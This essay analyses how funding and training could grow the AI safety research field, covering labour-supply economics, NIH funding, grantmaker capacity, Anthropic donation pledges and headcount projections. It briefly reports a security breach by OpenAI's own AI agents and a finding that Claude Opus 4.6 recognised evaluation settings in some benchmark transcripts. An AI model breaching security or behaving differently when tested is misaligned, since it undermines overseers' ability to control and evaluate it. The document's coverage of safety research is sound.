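A nonprofit that can't afford another researcher could hire one if a donor gave it more money. But if donors gave every employer in the field more money, the employers might just bid against one another for the same people. How much the field grows depends on how many more people higher pay brings in.

### Higher pay or more work

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when pay rises by one percent. Employers' spending on labour is pay multiplied by the amount of labour, so extra spending has to increase one or the other. If the elasticity is ε and spending rises to R times its old level, then

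new pay = old pay × R^(1/(1 + ε))

new labour = old labour × R^(ε/(1 + ε))

When the elasticity of labor supply is below 1, pay rises by more than the amount of work in percentage terms. With an elasticity of 0.3, if employers increase their total spending on pay by 30%, pay rates rise by about 22% and the amount of work rises by about 6%.

| Supply elasticity | 30% more spending: pay | 30% more spending: labour | Double spending: pay | Double spending: labour |
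|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30% | 0% | +100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +22% | +6% | +70% | +17% |
| 1 | +14% | +14% | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | +7% | +22% | +19% | +68% |

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $200,000 each, and donors raise the total wage bill from $200 million to $260 million. With an elasticity of 0.3, the field gains 62 researchers and everyone earns about $245,000. Each additional researcher costs about $960,000 a year, because most of the new money goes to people who already worked in the field.

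A field's elasticity is usually low at first and rises as people have time to train or move. At the ten-year elasticity of 2.4 for American petroleum engineers, about 70% of a small increase in spending pays for extra labour. Even if a country has a fixed number of researchers, a single employer can grow quickly by offering slightly more than its competitors.

### Research money and scientists' pay

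Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, applied this argument to American government spending on research, most of which pays salaries. Goolsbee used survey data to see how scientists' pay changed with this spending. Federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

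*Rerouting the pork barrel* found no such pay rise among engineers in fields with little military work, such as mining and civil engineering. If a general increase in the value of technical skills had caused the rises elsewhere, these engineers' pay should have risen too.

Goolsbee concluded that studies that treat all extra spending as extra research may therefore overstate the effect of government policy by 30 to 50%. If such a study found $100 million of additional research, the true amount would be $67 million to $77 million. Most of the money would still buy research, and the loss would be much smaller than an elasticity of 0.3 would imply. But companies without government contracts also have to pay scientists more, so they may cut their own research.

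Later studies mostly found smaller effects on pay. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that when subsidies raised companies' research employment by 10%, research spending rose by about 12%. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch tax scheme that covered part of researchers' wages. They estimated that a 10% increase in the covered fraction raised researchers' pay by about 2%. The estimated long-run effect was slightly larger, so the pay rise didn't disappear as more people had time to respond.

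*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is the most direct challenge to Goolsbee. It covers 26 industries in rich countries and more than 12,000 French companies. Governments may give more research money to growing industries or to struggling ones, and either habit would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this, Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's funding from national changes in military research, which depend largely on wars and politics.

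A 10% increase in public funding raised the number of research staff by about 5.6% across countries and 3.9% in French industries, with no clear rise in their pay. Moretti and colleagues concluded that researchers move easily into an industry from other industries or countries. The pay estimates are imprecise, though, so a moderate rise is possible.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because supply to one industry can be very elastic even when the total number of engineers barely changes. When an aerospace company hires an engineer from a carmaker, the aerospace company does more research and the carmaker does less. Similarly, a donor can add safety researchers by drawing engineers away from AI development.

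### Paying students instead of employers

Romer took Goolsbee's result as evidence that the American government was subsidising the wrong thing. Tax credits and research grants gave companies more money to hire scientists, but did nothing to make universities train more of them.

Defenders of these subsidies could reply that research also needs equipment, which companies can buy more of even if the number of scientists is fixed. Romer answered that equipment made up only 5 to 7% of research spending at universities, and that a government could subsidise it directly if it wanted more. This answer is weaker for AI safety, because computing is expensive and much easier to expand than the number of researchers. MATS already spends more on each fellow's computing than on the stipend. More money can therefore buy more experiments per researcher, at least until researchers have no time left to interpret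 the results.

They could also argue that a grant moves scientists to better projects even if it creates no new scientists. Romer doubted that governments could choose projects better than the market. Donors to AI safety, who think the market undervalues it, have less reason to share that doubt.

Romer thought American universities limited how many students higher pay could eventually attract to science and engineering. Among white students, 9% of those entering college planned to major in engineering, but only 5% of those who graduated had an engineering degree. In a group of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Romer suspected that universities kept science difficult partly to avoid moving staff and money between departments.

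Foreign students responded far more strongly than Americans. As American universities expanded their doctoral programmes between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates they awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to Americans rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

Romer therefore proposed two programmes, each costing about $1 billion a year. One would give universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate. The other would offer fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any university. A department that wanted the money would have to offer training that students found worthwhile, whereas students funded by a professor's research grant usually have to work on that professor's project.

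Romer also suggested offering the fellowships to a random selection of able school leavers and comparing them with the rest, so the government could see whether the money changed anyone's career. Few funders of training have run a test this informative.

Romer accepted that many new PhDs were already struggling to find academic posts, and wanted training that led to work in companies instead.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

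The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, offers a test of what happens when research money grows quickly and then stops growing. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the budget rose 76% after general inflation but only 66% after inflation in biomedical research costs, so some of the money went into higher prices.

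The NIH spent the money on larger grants as well as more of them. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new grants for individual scientists' projects rose by 30% and their average value by 59%, before adjusting for inflation. A larger grant can pay for more staff, and senior scientists hired many more postdoctoral researchers. About half of the additional foreign-born postdoctoral researchers had doctorates from outside the United States. The number of scientists running laboratories hardly changed.

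The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, when it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004 after general inflation. Applications kept rising because the boom had produced more scientists and those who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. The success rate of applications from first-time applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. For scientists who had held grants before, it fell from 35.1% to 23.6%.

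Such a slowdown is hard on newcomers because a field needs far fewer of them once it stops growing. A field that starts with 1,000 researchers, loses 5% of them a year and doubles in five years needs about 200 entrants in the first year and 346 in the fifth. Once it stops growing at 2,000, it needs only 100 a year. If universities are still producing 346, the field has no openings for more than two thirds of them. If the field doubles over ten years instead, it needs 227 entrants in the last year of growth, so the drop to 100 is smaller.

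Freeman and Van Reenen add that rapid growth is itself expensive. Opening five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of opening one, because the five compete for the same staff and equipment. They recommend gradual growth, along with reserve funds that universities could use to keep researchers employed when grants are scarce.

Young scientists' difficulties came only partly from the doubling. The average age of scientists winning their first major NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, and most of that increase came before 1998 or had causes from before then. Freeman and Van Reenen fault the NIH mainly for not using the new money to reverse the trend. They found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, although nobody knows how much research there would have been without it. Competition has since increased, with the NIH now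 funding about 10% of applications, where it once funded 60%, according to Statecraft's *What’s Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with the agency's former head of outside research funding.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders who can't wait for new scientists can try to redirect existing ones. The NIH sometimes offers money for research on a particular topic, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change topic. If scientists whose past work is far from the topic apply only when the grants are very large, changing topic must be difficult for them. The estimate also accounted for competition, since a large grant is less attractive if many others will apply.

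Myers found that even a small change of topic took a large amount of money. According to an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's topic by one standard deviation. Myers described that as a qualitatively small difference. These numbers imply original funding of about $330,000 a year.

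In the published version, Myers reports that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. Myers (2019) also pointed out in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change direction. Most grants pay for research itself, so scientists have to spend time learning a new subject before they have anything to put in an application.

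Moving someone from machine learning into AI safety should cost less. A biomedical laboratory has equipment, staff and years of samples tied to its topic, but a doctoral student who studies how language models reason could switch to studying how they deceive with much the same software. Donors could also pay for the change directly, for example by giving a professor a year's salary to learn interpretability without having to promise any papers. The $1 million figure is a better guide to the cost of moving an established laboratory.

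### Geriatric medicine

Romer's fellowships would work only if students wanted them. Too few doctors want fellowships in geriatric medicine, the care of older patients. In recent years roughly half of the places, and sometimes more, have stayed empty. Since the 1980s American foundations, above all the John A. Hartford Foundation, have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, research and better care in the field. Yet the number of certified geriatricians fell from about 10,000 in 2000 to little more than 7,000 in the early 2020s, while the population over 65 grew by more than half.

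Low pay is probably the main reason. A geriatrician trains for at least a year longer than a general internist but usually earns no more, and often less. Nearly all the patients have Medicare, which tends to pay less than private insurance, and their appointments take a long time. If a doctor gives up $150,000 by taking a year's fellowship instead of a job, and then earns $20,000 a year less for 30 years, the total loss is $750,000. A foundation that adds $75,000 to the fellowship makes up for a tenth of that.

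Status must matter too, since paediatricians are also poorly paid by doctors' standards but their specialty fills most of its training places. Medical students tend to find treating children, most of whom recover, more appealing than caring for frail patients with several incurable illnesses.

Recertification makes the decline look worse than it is. For the first few years after the certificate began in 1988, experienced doctors could get one without a fellowship, but they had to renew it every ten years. Many let it lapse and went on treating older patients, so part of the decline was only in certificates, though that can't explain the unfilled fellowships.

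The foundations may have prevented a steeper decline, and they paid for teachers and research that the field would otherwise have lacked. But they could not change what Medicare pays geriatricians throughout their careers. Hospital medicine drew from the same pool of internists and grew quickly because hospitals paid well for the work and required no extra training.

### Too few grantmakers

AI safety fellowships have far more applicants than places, so the field doesn't share geriatric medicine's shortage of applicants. Instead, it may have too few people who can decide how to spend its money. The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up to direct their giving. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Over about the same period,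 its technical safety team grew from one grant investigator to three. Grants per investigator therefore stayed at roughly $40 million to $47 million a year.

A member of the team reported that, with the new investigators, the grants achieved about as much per dollar as before. If the field had been short of good researchers to fund, the new investigators would probably have found mostly weaker proposals and made few extra grants, or worse ones. The result suggests that many good proposals had gone without funding in 2024 because nobody had time to find or assess them. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it spent too slowly on technical safety that year, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff. A former employee remembers promising proposals that the organisation rejected, or left waiting, for the same reason. One of its staff estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world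 do serious grantmaking in AI safety.

The evidence is limited because Coefficient Giving was judging its own grants and much of the research they paid for was unfinished. A larger grant total also doesn't show how many more people did research. If one researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, an extra $100 million would pay for about 330 people for a year. A pool of 900 people growing at 21% a year adds only about 190, so much of the money probably went into computing, higher pay, work planned for later years or people who were already in the field.

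A good grantmaker has to be able to judge research, so many would have to be experienced researchers, who are already scarce. Fifty more grantmakers would equal 5 or 6% of a pool of 900. The trade could still be worthwhile, because a grantmaker who gives away $47 million a year can pay for about 150 researchers, but only if those researchers exist and would otherwise work outside safety. If they already have safety jobs, faster grantmaking mainly raises their pay.

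Prizes need fewer grantmakers. In 1996 the XPRIZE foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. By 2004, when one team won, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million between them, and the foundation had not needed to guess which team was best. Success is much harder to define in AI safety. A prize for a method that detects lying in language models might go to one that works only on the judges' examples. Competitors also have to pay their own costs until they win, which excludes many people who need a salary. Small rewards for well-defined tasks, such as repeating an important experiment, seem more practical.

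### The Anthropic pledges

The money available could soon grow much faster than the number of grantmakers. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees can donate shares too, and the company matches their donations with shares of its own.

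Little of this is available yet. WFTV reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no legal deadline for passing the money to charities. The co-founders' promises aren't legally binding, and their value changes by about $11 billion with every 10% change in the share price.

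No fixed part of the money seems to be reserved for AI safety. Charities that work on poverty, global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a government savings programme for children. But even a small share would be large for the field. If the co-founders spent their $112 billion evenly over ten years and gave 1% to technical safety, that would be $112 million a year, not far below what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. At 5%, it would be $560 million a year, enough to employ nearly 1,900 people at $300,000 each, about twice a pool of 900.

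According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and assumes that OpenAI lists its shares as well.

AI safety has already lost one such source of money. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving large sums to the field, and some people left their jobs to start safety organisations. The exchange collapsed that November and the money stopped, so more people had to compete for the remaining grants, much as biomedical researchers did after 2003. Donors with AI shares could reduce this risk by selling some early and promising organisations several years of funding at a time.

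They could also gain influence over their own critics. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate a security breach by its own agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If future grants come from AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices. A donor who still holds Anthropic shares would lose money if research or a campaign led to strict limits on the company. An organisation that hopes for a grant may avoid criticising Anthropic even if no donor asks it to.

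Some critics fear that the money will favour the kind of technical research Anthropic does over campaigns to slow or stop AI development. Existing funding isn't very independent either. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of charitable funding for AI safety came from Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic. WFTV reports that they moved their stake to a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it. New donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic could make the field less dependent on one couple's judgement, but only if they don't all share the company's views.

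### Organisations that still lack money

Funders often say that AI safety is short of talent, while many organisations report that they are short of money. Both can be right. A research group that waits four months for a funding decision can't pay anyone in the meantime, even if the funder has plenty of money. A funder with high standards may also find too few projects it considers good, while the applicants it rejects still lack funding.

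The law adds to the difference because the private foundation behind Coefficient Giving can't fund political campaigns and faces tight limits on paying for lobbying. An advocacy group may therefore lack the money to hire capable people who are ready to start, while a research nonprofit has money but can't find a senior researcher. Coefficient Giving estimates that the projects it recommends to other donors typically achieve two to five times as much per dollar as its own least valuable safety grants, which implies that those projects still need more money.

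A funder could test the claim with a version of Romer's experiment. It could take 40 research proposals it considers about equally good, fund 20 at random, and record a year later how many people each group employs and where they worked before. If the funded groups grew mainly by hiring from other safety organisations, the money did little to grow the field. If they hired from outside the field while the unfunded groups stayed small, lack of money was holding the groups back.

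## How fast AI safety and interpretability research could grow

Interpretability has grown quickly even though donors have given little money specifically for it. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field built on a table of 323 events, lists only about $1 million of such grants. That figure leaves out general grants to organisations that do some interpretability, so donors' total support is higher. But companies clearly fund much of the work. One interpretability start-up, Goodfire, has raised $50 million from investors.

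### People, organisations and papers in interpretability

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten interpretability organisations with a total of 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the technical FTEs it counts. Anthropic has 40 of these, Goodfire 29, the research group Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. The other six have between two and eight each. Six of the ten opened in 2024.

The interpretability total of 122 could be too high or too low, because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. It includes all 40 people counted at Anthropic, though the company's safety researchers do other work too, and leaves out all 30 at Google DeepMind, though it has an interpretability team.

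The number of papers has grown much faster. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal or conference accepts them. The last column divides one count by the other, and the result is approximate because the two searches used different terms.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | All AI safety preprints | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
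| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Interpretability fell behind when chatbots drew many researchers into other safety topics, then caught up in 2025, when its count rose 2.6-fold. The search used narrow terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", because "interpretability" alone matched a lot of ordinary machine learning work. Some of the rise may therefore come from researchers adopting these terms for work they were already doing.

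### Skills, and who already has them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can detect that it is being tested. She records its internal activity during tests and ordinary conversations, then looks for a pattern that separates the two. She strengthens or weakens that pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. She also has to rule out simpler explanations, such as the test questions being longer.

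This work takes programming, linear algebra (the activity is a long list of numbers), statistics and a habit of doubting neat results. ARENA, a London course of four to five weeks for engineers moving into alignment, requires only Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Physicists, mathematicians and many engineers already meet those requirements. Anthropic reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, and doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning. Researchers in explainable machine learning, one of the main clusters of safety papers ETO lists, have backgrounds even closer to this work.

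Newcomers can learn the rest fairly quickly from a good mentor. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda reported that five of his eight fellows in one MATS cohort had minimal prior experience of interpretability and were doing very well. But he chooses fellows from a large pool of applicants. For a later cohort, he planned to take about 32 people into an online trial and about eight into the 12-week research phase. Because his fellows are so heavily selected, his results don't show how an average physicist would do.

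The skills in demand also change. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects on offer at four fellowships in December 2026 and describes them as bets on which research will matter. These priorities can change quickly. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described in December 2025 how Google DeepMind's team had switched from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems. Anthropic has used interpretability this way to check a model before release. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a method that turns internal activity into readable text showed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real conversations.

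Checks like this could give interpretability researchers steadier work than open-ended research does, because companies need the checks for every new model. They also suit people from neighbouring fields. For example, a statistician can help judge whether a detector works without knowing every theory of how models store concepts.

### More fellows than jobs

If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, that will be about twice the 1,100 full-time-equivalent technical and non-technical workers that McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

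Converting fellows to FTEs explains part of the puzzle. Someone who spends three months in a full-time fellowship adds a quarter of an FTE over the year. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a remote programme that also lasts three months but takes only 5 to 20 hours a week. At 12 hours a week, a SPAR fellow adds less than a tenth of an FTE. If half of 2,250 fellows were full-time and the other half worked 12 hours a week in a programme like SPAR's, together they would add about 370 FTEs.

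Part-time programmes probably account for many of the fellows, because they are easier to get into. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of around 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones.

Some people attend several programmes, so the forecast may count them more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one after the fellowship in question. If 11% of people finished two programmes in 2026, there would still be about 1,800 to 2,250 different people. These shares could be too low, since alumni may leave less prestigious programmes off their LinkedIn profiles, but even if a quarter of people finished two, there would be at least 1,600.

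McAleese's count also leaves out university researchers who don't belong to a safety organisation. An academic in the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggested checking Chinese research institutes for missing employers.

But the error would have to be very large. If 80% of 1,800 fellows found technical safety jobs, 1,440 people would join the field in a year. A field that grows by 21% a year and replaces the 10% who leave would need about 4,600 people already to absorb that many, nearly four times the upper estimate for 2025. Policy organisations take some fellows, but not enough to make up the difference.

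The remaining explanation is that many fellows don't get full-time jobs in the field, at least not within a year. *Where do AI safety fellows go* puts the share of alumni still working in AI safety at about 80%, which seems to contradict this, but that figure is a quick estimate based partly on AI tools and personal judgement, and it draws on profiles of only a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that the analysis found 218 MATS alumni, whereas MATS had reported 446. People who have left AI safety have less reason to mention a fellowship on their profiles, so the analysis is more likely to have missed them. If it found half of all alumni, and 80% of that half but only 40% of the other half work in the field, the true share is 60%.

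Someone "working in AI safety" may also be on an extended fellowship. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that 70% of its recent fellows were on funded extensions of up to six months. Someone who finishes a fellowship in June and an extension in December may still be looking for a first job at the end of the year.

Even Anthropic, a keen employer, hires few people through its own fellowship programme. It has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. If nearly all 200 belong to those cohorts, Anthropic hired at least 70 people in a little under two years, or about 40 a year. At that pace, about 36 employers would be needed to absorb 1,440 people in a year.

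The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that many of the 2,000 or more fellows hold short or part-time places and then study, take another placement or leave the field. Undercounting makes the mismatch look worse than it is, and so does counting repeat fellows more than once, though only slightly.

Programmes could test this by pooling their records into one entry per person, with the hours and dates of every fellowship. A year later they would need to contact everyone, including people without an up-to-date profile, and record jobs separately from extensions and degrees. It would be faster to ask the 20 largest employers how many former fellows they hired for technical safety work in 2026. A total of 300 would mean that most fellows didn't get jobs, while 1,000 would mean that the headcounts are badly wrong.

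### Three projections

The projections below start from 600 and from 1,200 technical FTEs, the two ends of the range for 2025. They calculate safety's share by dividing FTEs by the number of NeurIPS authors, which was 25,677 that year, and assume that the number of authors grows by 30% a year. That number recently grew by 39%, and a commenter on McAleese's post put growth in AI capabilities research at 30 to 40%. Safety's share starts at 2.3% to 4.7%, but changes in the share matter more than its level because the comparison is rough.

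| Projection | FTEs after 5 years | Share after 5 years | FTEs after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 21% a year | 1,560–3,110 | 1.6–3.3% | 4,040–8,070 |
| Mentors limit growth, slower case | 860–1,720 | 0.9–1.8% | 1,240–2,470 |
| Mentors limit growth, faster case | 2,140–4,290 | 2.2–4.5% | 7,660–15,300 |
| Companies reassign 400 people in the first year, then 21% growth | 2,410–3,970 | 2.5–4.2% | 6,260–10,300 |

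#### Growth at 21% a year

If this rate lasts, the pool will grow tenfold in about 12 years, to 6,000 or 12,000 people by 2037. Tenfold growth takes about nine years at 30% but more than 16 at 15%. The starting count matters less than the growth rate, because a field that starts half as large is less than four years behind.

There are some signs of a slowdown. One reader thought McAleese's curves were flattening, and McAleese replied that the data stopped in September 2025, before some of that year's new organisations had opened. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024 but only 7 in 2025, and a missing quarter can't explain such a large drop. But researchers tend to notice new organisations late, and older ones can hire without changing this count. The drop therefore gives more reason to doubt that the number of organisations will keep growing by 24% a year than to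 expect slower hiring.

#### Mentors set the limit

If every junior needs an experienced supervisor, and the number of juniors per senior stays constant, the pool can grow only as fast as the number of seniors. In the earlier examples, seniors who each guided two juniors for three years produced growth of about 29% a year, after allowing for training time. With one junior each and four years of training, growth was 7.5% a year.

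The field's estimated growth of 21% lies between the two. To sustain that rate, each senior would have to supervise about 1.5 juniors all year round, assuming that training takes three years, 80% of juniors stay, and 10% of seniors leave each year. At MATS, the number of fellows per mentor fell from 2.25 in summer 2024 to 1.2 two years later, which is below 1.5, but the mentors may also supervise colleagues at work.

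Interpretability alone needs few entrants. To grow by 21% in a year while losing 10% of its members, a pool of 122 people has to recruit about 38. Five mentors with eight fellows each could train that many. But most of those fellows would then need supervision in their jobs, which is harder to supply than the training.

Bringing in experienced people is one way around the limit. cleverhack lists a new MATS residency of 6 to 24 months, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 researchers who can work largely independently. Anthropic has started a shorter residency for established technical leaders. A pool of 600 with two juniors per senior has 200 seniors, so 30 more would increase their number by 15%. The gain is smaller if residents already work on AI safety or prefer not to supervise anyone.

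#### Companies reassign researchers

The size of this jump depends on how many people companies are willing to move, and there seems to be no public count of their researchers. If 4,000 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI could do technical safety research, moving 10% of them would add 400 people, equal to 1.5 to 2.7 years of growth at 21%. Moving 5% to 25% would add 200 to 1,000 people.

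Anthropic's recent reassignments show that such moves are possible, but other companies may not make them, and the people who move may not stay. Many of them may also do something other than research. Companies told MATS that they separate research on new safety methods from the work of building those methods into products, and that they usually fill the product jobs with their own engineers. Making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions takes senior engineering skill and is hard to learn outside the company. If half of the 400 did product work, the research pool would gain 200 people.

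The transfer raises safety's share only temporarily. With a starting pool of 600 FTEs, it lifts the share from 2.3% to 3.4% in the first year. If the pool then grows by 21% a year and the number of NeurIPS authors by 30% a year, the share returns to 2.3% about five years later. With a starting pool of 1,200, the return takes less than two and a half years.

Safety researchers remain well below a third of AI researchers in every projection. Even if the number of NeurIPS authors stayed at its 2025 level, a pool of safety researchers growing by 21% a year would take 10 to 14 years to reach a third of that number.

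### Research with AI

Headcount projections are most useful if people keep doing roughly the same work, and AI is already changing that work. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got more out of these tools than juniors because they could tell when the AI had designed something badly. Juniors often accepted the AI's code unchanged, and someone had to rewrite it later.

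The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected judgement to become more valuable, including the ability to choose research questions and direct AI systems.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two could go together. A research project takes a junior 100 hours of coding and experiments, and a senior 20 hours to choose the question and check the results. A senior with 1,000 hours a year can guide 50 such projects, which keep about three juniors busy. If AI cuts the juniors' part from 100 hours to 10, one junior can do all of it in about a third of their time. The senior still has time for only 50 projects, so the field produces no more research. If AI also halves the senior's part, the senior can guide 100 projects, but those projects still need less than one full-time junior.

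Real projects don't divide as neatly as this example, and making experiments easier to run may create new work for junior researchers. Still, the example suggests that a funder who wants to know how much AI speeds up safety research should look at how long it takes to check a result, not just to write code. The surge in preprints doesn't show how large the speedup is, since many came from people who were new to the subject.

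The employers' expectations are informed guesses. When a reader asked whether MATS had checked the forecasts in its similar 2024 report, the interviewer replied that MATS had not formally checked them but thought they had been right in direction.

Fewer junior jobs could also mean fewer seniors later. In the faster mentoring case, cutting the number of juniors per senior from two to one reduces growth from 29% a year to about 13%. AI may offset some of this by letting juniors learn faster. If experiments that used to take a month take a week, a junior sees four times as many ideas succeed or fail in the same time. If this shortened training from three years to two, growth would recover to about 24%. Employers who cut junior posts to save money now would be relying on that faster learning, or on AI replacing senior researchers as well.

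### Training before AI catches up

Whether there is time to train people depends on when AI will match the best human researchers, and forecasts differ widely. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez argues that the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. Rodriguez reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI might match the best human researchers within "a couple of months", but in his own announcement in November, Patel gave a couple of years. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

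Rodriguez reports a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects in case little time is left. If switching to AI safety takes three months and only a year remains, a person has nine useful months. Someone who waits another month to switch loses more than a tenth of that time. The table applies the same calculation to slower routes, with 15 months for a fellowship and extension and 6.5 years for a newly funded American doctorate, and counts only the years after training.

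| Route | 1 year until AI matches the best researchers | 2 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month switch | 9 months | 1.75 years | 12.75 years |
| Fellowship with extension | None | 9 months | 11.75 years |
| New doctoral place | None | None | 6.5 years |

The slower routes are somewhat better than they look, because fellows and doctoral students do research while they train. Three months is optimistic for many people making the switch. Rodriguez admits that switching is hard and that people quite often give up once they see how much work it takes. A machine-learning engineer who moves to a safety team at the same company could do it in that time, but an outsider may need longer just to get through one employer's hiring process.

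If the pool grew by 21% a year, it would be 46% larger in two years, and most of the added people would be those who are already training or ready to move. Reassigning 400 people would enlarge the pool by 33 to 67% within months.

Rodriguez has an interest in persuading people to switch, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. The advice also depends heavily on the forecast. And people may still be useful after AI matches them. If AI systems do most safety research, someone still has to decide whether to trust their results, and a person who has spent years finding flaws in such work may be especially good at that.

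A donor can average over several forecasts. Suppose she thinks two years and 13 years are equally likely. A three-month switch then gives 7.25 useful years on average, and a doctorate gives 3.25. The doctorate is the better investment only if a useful year after it is more than 2.2 times as valuable as one after the switch, before counting the doctorate's higher cost.
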